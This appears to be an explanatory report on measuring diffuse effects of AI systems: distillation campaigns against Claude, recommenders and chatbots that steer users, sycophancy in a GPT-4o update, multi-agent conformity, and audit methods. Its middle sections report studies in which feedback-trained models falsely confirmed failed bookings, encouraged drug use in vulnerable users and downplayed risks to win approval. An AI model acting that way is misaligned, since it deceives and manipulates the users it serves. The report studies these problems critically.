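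White's team also started with one specific suspicion from other evidence. Searching for unknown interactions would be much harder, because 1,000 drugs form 499,500 possible pairs, and a test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless pairs would produce about 25,000 false alarms for a single symptom. Comparing people within the same logs doesn't remove every bias, since those who search for two drugs may be older or sicker than those who search for one. The same cautions apply to chatbot conversations, which AI companies now analyse in bulk with methods meant to protect users' privacy.

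### Copying a model through its answers

Many answers together can also reveal a lot about the system that gave them. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it without permission. One good answer about a spreadsheet adds little to training, but millions of answers can transfer some of the teacher's skill.

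In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and that MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a programmer who uses Claude at work.

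Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with real data and complete reasoning. A reviewer would have no reason to object to that prompt alone, but Anthropic describes variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all focused on the same narrow skill.

Links between the accounts also helped reveal the campaigns. Accounts that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. In Moonshot's case, information attached to the requests matched the public profiles of the company's senior staff. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

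Some networks mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made them harder to detect. The same problem arises outside model copying, because someone can divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

### Larger campaigns and a dispute over the word "attack"

In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had found. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives the company's figures as 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, the numbers were much higher. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists these totals:

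| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

Some of the requests came from people who had no part in the copying. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A customer might have wanted help with a real program, so even someone who knew the customer's purpose would have found nothing wrong with the request. Anthropic also says another company, SenseTime, bought records of conversations with Claude from outside vendors.

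An AI company that sees only its own share of the requests may not see the full pattern either, just as a reviewer who sees only one account may not. In a joint advisory published in September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese developers and said they deliberately spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection at any single point.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Alibaba had not answered the *Global Times* when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). The expert quoted in the article,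 Tian Feng, said Anthropic was trying to hold back China's progress. Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

Both sides agree that distillation is a normal method but disagree about whether these companies used it improperly. Anthropic bases its accusation on fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service as well as the number of requests. The detailed figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The American agencies back the general accusation. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model improved, and Anthropic would need separate evidence for its February statement that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models.

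Anthropic has since made Claude's answers less useful to copy. For example, Claude now gives a summary of its internal reasoning instead of the full text. Like adding noise to a database, this also gives honest users less information. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, Anthropic said early evidence suggested that new methods had cut data harvesting by around 90% to 99%. A 99% cut to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 1.5 million, while a 90% cut would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as Anthropic reported for all three companies in February.

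## Could the system itself learn to steer its users?

The companies accused of distilling Claude trained their models on its answers. Developers can also train a model on how people react to its answers, by rewarding it for clicks, return visits or thumbs-up ratings. A model can earn these rewards by learning what people want, but it could also earn them by *steering*, which means changing people to make them easier to predict, please or profit from. A reviewer would not object to a news app that puts a football story first, even if the app does so because football fans are easier to predict.

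### Learning and steering

Most machine learning assumes that predictions do not affect what they predict. *Performative prediction* is the study of cases where they do. For example, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes customers who change their finances to suit a credit model, which then stops working.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, judge a model by its *performative risk*, the average error it makes once people have responded to it. Suppose an operator uses model φ and is thinking of replacing it with model θ. *D*(φ) describes how people behave now, *D*(θ) describes how they would behave with the new model, and Risk(θ, *D*) is the new model's average error on people who behave as in *D*. The performative risk is then

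PR(θ) = Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The first term after the second equals sign is the model's error on people as they are, and reducing it is learning. The part in square brackets is how much the error changes because people change. A model that makes this part negative lowers its error by steering people.

Suppose a reader opens a news app once a day and picks either a science story or a sports story. The app currently shows the two in random order, and the reader picks science on 60% of days, with no pattern. A new model will predict the reader's choice and put that story on top. If it always predicts science, it will be wrong on 40% of days at first, and learning more about this reader couldn't reduce that.

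But the order of the stories also affects the reader's habits. After a month with science on top, the reader picks it on 70% of days. Sport is more habit-forming because there is always another match to follow, so after a month with sport on top, the reader picks it on 90% of days.

| | Wrong at first | Wrong after a month | Change due to steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict science | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
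| Always predict sport | 60% | 10% | −50 points |

Sport is the worse guess about the reader's existing taste, but it has the lower performative risk. It wins by narrowing the reader's taste.

The winner depends on how long the developer measures. If the reader's habits change all at once after 30 days, the sport model makes 18 mistakes in those 30 days and the science model makes 12. In each later 30-day period, the sport model makes 3 and the science model makes 9. Their totals are equal after 60 days, so the science model would win a one-month trial and the sport model would win a three-month trial.

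Retraining alone would not move the app from science to sport. Once the app always puts science on top, the reader picks science 70% of the time in the new data, so science still looks like the best prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model *performatively stable* and compare it to an echo chamber. The training process can find that sport scores better only by comparing models after people have responded to them. The possible gain also depends on the operator's performative power, which is its ability to change people's behaviour. An operator without that power can gain only by predicting behaviour better.

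### Does training discover steering?

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents small tests to find out which training methods exploit such opportunities. It calls an incentive *present* if steering would improve the score, and *hidden* if the training method would not learn to act on it. In the news app, the incentive to promote sport is present from the start but hidden from a method that minimizes only today's error.

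In one test, a program plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers rewarded the program only for the current round, so they expected it to defect.

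With ordinary training, it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that tended to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored well and were copied more often. Large populations often learned to cooperate, although the reward had not changed. A company makes a similar selection by hand when it tries several recommenders and keeps the one with the best figures after a month.

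Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards, also failed the test, even without a population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The program usually repeated its previous move, so it mostly cooperated in rounds when it was also being rewarded for having cooperated before. Q-learning then counted that reward toward the estimated value of the new move.

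Krueger and colleagues found that moving the programs between copies of the game, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different program, worked as a remedy in these tests. This remedy did not work well in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that showing people a topic makes them more interested in it, so we can't use it to estimate how strongly real readers respond.

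Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared short and long horizons in a simulation in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulated users chose more predictably when they had certain tastes, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The researchers scored the recommendations by both the users' tastes at the time and their initial tastes.

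| Recommender trained for | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 |

An operator that looked only at engagement would choose the second recommender, even though its suggestions had no value by users' original standards. The short-term recommender moved users in the same direction, but less.

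People's original tastes are an imperfect standard, since someone who discovers jazz and loves it has changed too. Carroll and colleagues therefore based the penalty partly on how tastes would have developed with random recommendations. They designed the simulation so that steering would be rewarded, and they note that this may not be true of every real service.

### Chatbots trained for approval

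In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models, mainly a version of Llama 3, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The model learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, because they rated that answer higher.

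In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made only 2% of the users respond well to encouragement to do it. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could give opposite answers to two people whose descriptions differed only in their character traits. It could target users even when their descriptions did not call them gullible.

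Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect this model's harmful behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved scores on those tests but hardly reduced the behaviour. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk people out of their trips instead. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather, a question that a reviewer would probably approve.

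Encouraging someone who already wants to take drugs pleases them without changing what they want, so it is not steering in the strict sense. Talking someone out of a trip is closer to steering, because it does change what they want. In a third setting, users were undecided about doing something risky and gave better ratings later if they went ahead. The model learned to play down the risks, which is also closer to steering. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, and none of their experiments involved real users.

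Later work has used newer models and, in some cases, real people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models to win over simulated buyers, voters and social media users. Misleading or otherwise harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts, but fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5% of Llama's. The simulated audience stayed the same, so the models could learn what persuaded it but could not benefit from changing it.

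In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a chatbot partly to attract "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to random groups of real users. The most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, or about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

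After the training, the chatbot also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, so the training had rewarded goodbyes. The chatbot could get more hearts this way without changing what users wanted.

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, said it could retrain its model on live interactions in about five hours. According to daily.dev, the model learned to avoid low scores by asking unnecessary questions and issuing faulty commands. Five hours is too short for a slow change in someone's taste to affect the reward, so such training may be less likely to produce steering like that in the news app. The incentive could return if a developer also chose between versions by how many customers stayed for several months.

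### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

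The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the few users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required before release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive reactions and released it. The problem became clear over the next two days as staff monitored usage and feedback. They changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began a full rollback to the previous version on Monday.

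*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default personality couldn't suit them all. It also admitted that the company had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The episode shows that rewarding a model for users' approval can help shift its answers in an unwanted direction, and that an A/B test based on the same kind of approval may miss the problem. OpenAI reported a change in the model's behaviour but no lasting change in its users, most of whom had the update for only a few days, so the episode does not show that the model steered them.

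### Forecasts that fulfil themselves

A system could also influence people without anyone rewarding it for approval. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the AI researcher Abram Demski, describes a machine trained only to make accurate predictions. People consult it about more and more things, so its predictions begin to affect what happens, and it may come to favour self-fulfilling ones.

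Even simple predictors can steer people without having an aim. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* discusses the complaint that a poor credit score makes borrowing more expensive, which can cause the financial trouble the score predicted.

Economists asked in the 1950s whether a public forecast could be accurate if people react to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon found that at least one accurate forecast exists whenever the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. But a system trained to get the best score might not choose an accurate forecast.

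Suppose a trusted forecaster announces the probability *p* that a bank will fail, and customers' reactions make the true probability 0.1 + 0.8*p*. We score the forecast by its squared error, which is (1 − *p*)² if the bank fails and *p*² if it survives. If forecasts had no influence, this rule would reward honesty.

| Announced probability | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
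| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only accurate forecast, 50%, gets the worst score because it leaves the outcome as uncertain as possible. The two extreme forecasts score equally well, although one makes the bank almost certain to survive and the other makes it almost certain to fail.

The main objection is that developers usually train predictors on records of past events. A forecast cannot change those events, so this training gives a self-fulfilling forecast no advantage. The ordinary learners that passed Krueger's tests support this objection.

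The argument that the system would not learn to steer its users becomes weaker if developers keep retraining it on new data. Suppose people ask the system what they will do next and often do what it says. Predictions that work well as suggestions will come true more often, so the new data will contain more of the behaviour they describe, and the next version will predict it more confidently. This could happen without any part of the system searching for self-fulfilling forecasts. It is still conjecture that a very capable predictor would go further and choose its forecasts for their effects.

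### Aim or side effect

A system can also influence people's values without being rewarded for it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models assistants that learn their users' values and, by acting on them, pull users back towards their earlier values.

In a simplified version of their equations, changing circumstances call for people's values to move by one point a month, and people close a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so they end up 10 points behind. Each person is then given an assistant that has a picture of their values. Each month, the picture closes a tenth of the gap between it and the user's actual values, and the assistant pulls the user a tenth of the way back towards the picture. The picture ends up 10 points behind the user, and the user ends up 20 points behind the circumstances. The assistant has made its users slower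 to change, and so easier to predict, because its picture of them is out of date. The strength of the pull is an assumption, so the model shows how this could happen but not how large the effect would be.

A developer could tell a learned aim from a side effect by changing what the training rewards and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the news app promotes sport because sports fans become predictable later, it should stop when the developer trains it to predict only each reader's first day. If it promotes sport because the publisher supplies more sports stories, the new reward should make little difference.

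The experiments by Williams and colleagues come close to such a test. The model's advice depended on which kind of user would reward it, and when the researchers blocked one way of getting good ratings, the model learned another with further training. These results are good evidence that the reward drove the behaviour, but they aren't evidence that the model planned ahead, since Q-learning reached a similar result in Krueger's test by crediting the wrong move. In its written reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so that reasoning doesn't settle whether it planned ahead either.

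*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a model is rarely the only cause of changes in its data. For example, a reader might turn to sport because the World Cup has started. A model's accuracy is also not a reliable guide to how much it has learned about people, because *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves that there is a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the paper's worst case, a model's predictions come true for the people it learns from, while the wider population does the opposite.

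The same question arises for groups of systems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot only tries to increase engagement or remove content that people dislike, but together they systematically shift users' political views. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the paper attributes a goal to a system only when doing so helps predict what the system will do. For example, we can predict a termite colony's behaviour well by attributing to it the goal of building a mound, even though a single termite may not have that goal.

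By that standard, a steady political drift doesn't show that the bots share a goal, because many small biases could add up to the same drift. Suppose an operator switches off a tenth of the bots. If the drift slows by about a tenth, we can explain it as a sum of separate effects. If the remaining bots change what they remove until the drift returns to its old speed, it would be more useful to describe them as pursuing a goal together. Hammond and colleagues called the subject speculative and knew of no example of such collective agency among advanced AI agents.

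## How could anyone detect an effect that no single answer shows?

Switching off a tenth of the moderation bots could help explain a drift in political views, but someone would have to notice the drift first. Suppose a million people ask an assistant whether to take a train or a plane, and half of them would have taken the train without its advice. The assistant slightly favours the train, so 50.5% take it. That adds 5,000 train journeys, but a reviewer checking the answers would approve every one.

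Counting people's choices works better than reading the answers, if there are enough people. When *n* people each choose the train with probability *p*, the share who take it has a standard error (the typical size of its chance variation) of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

| People counted | Standard error | Half-point shift, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 points | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1 |
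| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 10 |

Nobody could detect a shift of half a percentage point among 100 people, because the share could easily be 45% or 55% by chance. Among a million people, chance would almost never produce a shift that large.

This calculation assumes that people choose independently and that we know the share would otherwise have been 50%. The second assumption is usually harder to justify. If fuel prices rose in the same month, that could have produced the same half-point increase. Counting more people would make the estimate of the share more precise, but it wouldn't show which cause changed it.

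An average can also hide a bigger effect on a few people, as Li and colleagues point out. If the assistant moves a tenth of its users by five points and the rest not at all, the average shift is still half a point. Looking at subgroups could reveal this, though it also increases the risk of a chance finding.

### Biases that depend on the size of a group

Copies of a model can also behave differently together than they do alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026). At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last five encounters, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a group.

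An agent with such a short memory can be in only 1,365 different states. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word in every state, then simulated agents that followed those probabilities. The simulated results closely matched those of groups in which the models themselves played. This method let them simulate groups of up to a million agents, according to Quadir, who wrote the university's announcement.

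In groups of 24 agents, interaction sometimes strengthened a preference individuals already had. It also reversed some preferences and created new ones in groups whose members had none. When the words were "her" and "his", individual agents leaned almost equally in all four models. Yet the Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while the GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

Larger groups more reliably settled on the same word from run to run. As GPT-4o groups grew, the share of runs in which they chose "African" over "White" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100%. A word that gets an early lead by luck can quickly spread through a small group, but such accidents matter less in a large one, so the result depends more on how the model tends to respond to past encounters.

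Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more reversed this preference. A test with five agents would have missed this. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so the researchers recommend testing a range of sizes.

Every group consisted of copies of one model, and all four models are now old. The "bias" is a difference between what agents choose alone and what they choose together. This difference doesn't necessarily harm anyone. The agents also influenced one another directly, unlike people who ask a chatbot separate questions.

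*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* describes earlier work in which agents see the opinions of the whole group and each adopts an opinion with probability ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]. Here *m* is that opinion's lead as a share of the group, and β measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 51 of 100 agents hold the opinion, *m* is 0.02. After everyone reconsiders, the expected lead is tanh(0.02β), or about 0.02β. If β is 1.5, the lead grows to about 0.03 and keeps growing until most agents agree, but if β is 0.5, it shrinks to about 0.01 and continues toward zero.

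A group therefore reaches agreement only if β is above 1. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured β for three newer models, including GPT-5 mini, in groups of 20 to 500. β stayed about the same or rose slightly as the groups grew, which suggests that large groups are at least as prone to unwanted agreement as the groups of 50 in the main experiments. Some earlier groups stopped agreeing above a certain size. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to the agents' ability to perceive the majority. Such a limit could change with how a developer presents the other agents' opinions, so a test should present them as the finished product will.

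### When an A/B test gives the wrong answer

An A/B test would control for fuel prices, because a price rise would affect both groups equally. But the test can fail if the groups affect each other.

Suppose a company's assistant advises two guesthouses, Ash and Birch, to charge $100 a night. The company tests a new version that recommends $110 and gives it only to Ash. Each booking is for one night.

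| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $100 | 40 bookings, $4,000 | 40 bookings, $4,000 |
| Ash charges $110, Birch charges $100 | 26 bookings, $2,860 | 52 bookings, $5,200 |
| Both charge $110 | 38 bookings, $4,180 | 38 bookings, $4,180 |

In the test, Ash used the new version and earned $2,340 less than Birch. But if both guesthouses used it, each would earn $180 more than before. Ash lost 14 bookings in the test because 12 guests went to Birch and two stayed at home. When both guesthouses charge $110, nobody can save money by switching, so each loses only the two who stay at home. Based on the test, the company would reject a version that increases its customers' revenue, and would miss that launching it would raise prices across the town.

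In *Price Experimentation and Interference*, Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) showed that, for small price changes, the error in such a test comes from the effect each group has on the other. A test of higher prices can wrongly show a loss when the true effect is a gain, but it gets the direction right when the true effect is a loss. They applied their model to published estimates for Airbnb and found that a test that randomised listings could get the direction wrong in every market in the data. This calculation does not show that Airbnb has made this mistake.

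Tests of recommender systems can have a similar problem. Johari and colleagues cite research in which two recommenders learn from the same data during a test, which can make the better one look worse. For example, if a new recommender finds good songs by recommending unfamiliar ones, the old recommender can learn about those songs from the shared data without risking bad recommendations itself.

The company could randomise guests instead, showing half of them $110 at both guesthouses and the other half $100, so that no guest sees a cheaper alternative. This works if there are plenty of rooms, but if rooms are scarce, guests who see the lower price may fill them and leave none for the others. Johari, Li and Liskovich (2020), in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms*, therefore propose randomising guests and listings at the same time. Suitable versions of this design are unbiased when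 rooms are very scarce or very plentiful, and have fairly little bias in between.

*The Double Diagonal Estimator* (2026) proposes a new method for analysing such experiments. In the paper's simplified market, the new method underestimates the true effect, while the standard method overestimates it. A company could therefore use both to get a range that contains the true effect, as long as its market resembled the model. However, *Interference, Bias, and Variance in Two-Sided Marketplace Experimentation* (2021) found that choosing the share of people to treat to minimise bias can make the estimate noisier.

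None of these methods reveals an effect that has already reached everyone. If years of advice from the assistant have led travellers to think $110 is a normal price, those in both groups will accept it. The experiments with Facebook's and X's feeds had the same limitation.

### Four ways to compare whole populations

The company could give every guesthouse the new version in some randomly chosen towns and the old version in the others. Ash and Birch would then charge the same price, and comparing the towns would show the correct gain of $180. Randomising whole regions or networks in this way can identify a system's effect on a whole community, including effects that pass between its members.

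However, people in the same town provide less information than the same number of unrelated people, because local events affect them all. Suppose a million people live in 100 towns of 10,000, and the correlation between the choices of two people in the same town is 0.01. By the formula used earlier for correlated answers, each town provides as much information as about 99 independent people, and all 100 towns provide as much as about 9,900. If half the towns get the new version, the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is too large for a half-point shift to be detected.

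Travellers may also compare prices in neighbouring towns, so researchers sometimes instead group sellers by how closely they compete. Holtz and Aral (2020) tried this in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments*, using a simulation based on Airbnb data and linking sellers whose listings could replace each other. They found the approach promising, but some refinements they tested made the results more biased and noisier.

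A **switchback experiment** switches everyone between two versions of the system from period to period, in random order. This can identify the immediate effect on a whole market, even one that can't be divided into regions. The method suits traffic advice because most jams clear overnight and so don't carry over into the next day's results.

A switchback test works less well when effects carry over from one period to the next. Suppose both guesthouses charge $110 in some months and $100 in others, and at each guesthouse six guests who would have come in an expensive month wait for a cheap one. With equal numbers of each kind of month, a guesthouse earns $3,520 from 32 bookings in an expensive month and $4,600 from 46 in a cheap one, so the test again gives the wrong sign. A switchback on X would have a similar problem, because people who follow new accounts while the algorithm is on keep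 seeing posts from those accounts after it is turned off.

An operator can keep a long-term holdout group, a random sample of perhaps 1% of users who stay on the old system for several years. Comparing them with other users can identify slow-building effects of a person's own use. A three-month study could miss the hypothetical rise in hostility of 0.01 standard deviations a month, but after five years the rise would total 0.6 standard deviations, which even a fairly small study could detect.

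A holdout group, like the feed experiments, can't identify effects that come through other people. Leaving a few whole regions on the old system could capture both those effects and the direct ones, but the operator would have to withhold any improvements from everyone there for years.

In a **natural experiment**, an outage, a court order or a gradual launch changes who can use a system, so researchers can compare places or periods without running an experiment themselves. Suppose the travel assistant goes offline in one region for a month. The share of trips by train falls there from 50.5% to 50.2%, while it rises elsewhere from 50.5% to 50.7%. If the two regions would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the assistant had been adding half a percentage point to the share of trips by train.

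That assumption may be wrong, since whatever caused the outage could also have disrupted travel. An outage can show the effect of losing new answers, but not the effect of habits people formed from old ones. Small investors' trades stopped matching ChatGPT's views when it was offline, which is good evidence of its day-to-day influence but little evidence of what investors had already learned from it.

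### What outsiders can measure

People outside a company can sample a chatbot's answers, as Irregular did with passwords. For recommenders, they can create *scripted accounts*, which watch or click on items according to fixed rules, and record what the service recommends. These accounts can show that recommendations differ, but not how much the recommendations add to what people would choose without them. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) also notes that realistic scripted accounts are hard to design. Some fail to represent the rare people who watch a lot of extreme content, and others watch far more of it than any real person does.

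The paper proposes this method instead:

1. Several bots watch the same sequence of videos, so that YouTube has the same information about each of them.
2. One bot goes on watching what a real user watched, while the others follow YouTube's recommendations according to fixed rules.
3. The researchers compare how partisan the videos are.

Suppose the real user's next 100 videos include 30 partisan ones, while a bot that follows recommendations watches only 20. The recommender alone would have led to less partisan viewing, so the user's own choices account for the difference. If the bot had watched 40 partisan videos, the recommender would have been pushing towards them. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) distinguishes such counterfactual measures from simpler ones, such as how closely different users' ratings correlate. Bots can show what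 a service offers, but not whether it changes users' opinions, because bots have no opinions.

Researchers can use browser extensions to measure effects on real people without a company's permission. Extensions that rearranged X's feed and Google's results made randomised experiments possible. But extensions cover only people willing to install them, and they often miss what those people do on their phones. They also change the page for only a small number of volunteers, so they can't capture effects that spread between users.

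People can also donate their own records. These cover real use over a long time, but donors may differ from other users, and a record of what someone saw doesn't show what they would have done otherwise. Public collections of chatbot conversations can also be unrepresentative. WildChat, for example, contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026).

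### Researchers' access under EU law

Companies hold much of the information that outsiders lack, including the results of their own A/B tests. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to request data from online platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. Peers (2026) notes in *Digital Services Act* that the European Commission added ChatGPT to the list of these services in August 2026. The Commission classified it as a search engine because the Act has no category for AI services.

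Researchers can ask for publicly available data under Article 40(12). The European Commission (2025) says they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data. They may access only what they need to study *systemic risks*, which include harm to elections, public health and minors.

Article 40(4) covers non-public data, such as how a platform profiles its users. The Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that researchers must submit a detailed application to a national regulator and show that they qualify as "vetted researchers". Coimisiún na Meán decides most cases because most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

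The application portal opened on 28 October 2025. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). The next day, Brandstätter reported that no researcher had yet obtained data (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, the researcher Katrin Weller told a conference in Hamburg that regulators still had not approved any application, according to Bruns (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026).

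One team applied for TikTok data the day the portal opened and was rejected on 19 February. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) says the application failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved that its members qualified as vetted researchers and had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests. Studying several platforms is harder still, because researchers must apply separately for each one.

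The Commission has had more success enforcing access to public data. It fined X in its first non-compliance decision under the Act. In July 2026, it accepted X's plan to meet its duties on transparency and researchers' access, and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026).

Platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a public library that lets people search these documents with an AI assistant. The documents could help researchers decide which data to request, but researchers would still need the data itself.

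### What an operator can test before release

Before anyone uses its model, an operator can put the same request to it thousands of times in separate conversations, which can't affect one another. If the travel assistant ought to recommend the train half the time, 40,000 answers would give a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, so a half-point lean would be two standard errors from an even split. That would justify a larger test, and a million answers would leave almost no doubt about whether a lean of that size was real.

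The operator would still have to decide how often the assistant should recommend the train, and repeat the test for the many ways people phrase the question. The test also measures what the model recommends, not what people do.

The operator could simulate a population of users to estimate what people would do. The method of Flint and colleagues makes very large simulations practical by recording a model's probabilities once and then reusing them. But simulated users may not behave like people. In the two-road game, GPT agents that received the warning crowded onto one road, while people given the same warning spread out. A simulation using those agents would have predicted a traffic jam that didn't happen.

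### Analysing conversations in bulk

After release, an operator can look for patterns in real conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to do this for Claude. It works as follows:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with.
2. The system converts the answers to embeddings and groups similar ones.
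3. A model gives each group a title and a short summary.
4. The system arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can explore.

The researchers estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

Clio found patterns that reviewers could not have seen in single conversations. In one group, many accounts had asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. In another group, many accounts had used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexual role-play. A simple search for matching text would have missed several of the schemes Clio found.

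In these cases, Clio detected coordinated users, but it was not used to look for a tendency in Claude's own answers. To find one, an analyst would have to record something about each answer, such as which form of transport Claude recommended, and compare the totals with a suitable baseline.

### How often Clio is wrong

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to show what people commonly use Claude for, but detecting a slight lean might require a much lower error rate.

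Suppose Claude recommends trains and planes equally often, but the model classifying the conversations mislabels 4% of the train recommendations as planes and 2% of the plane recommendations as trains. The measured share of train recommendations would then be 49% instead of 50%. This one-point error is twice the half-point shift, and analysing more conversations would not reduce it.

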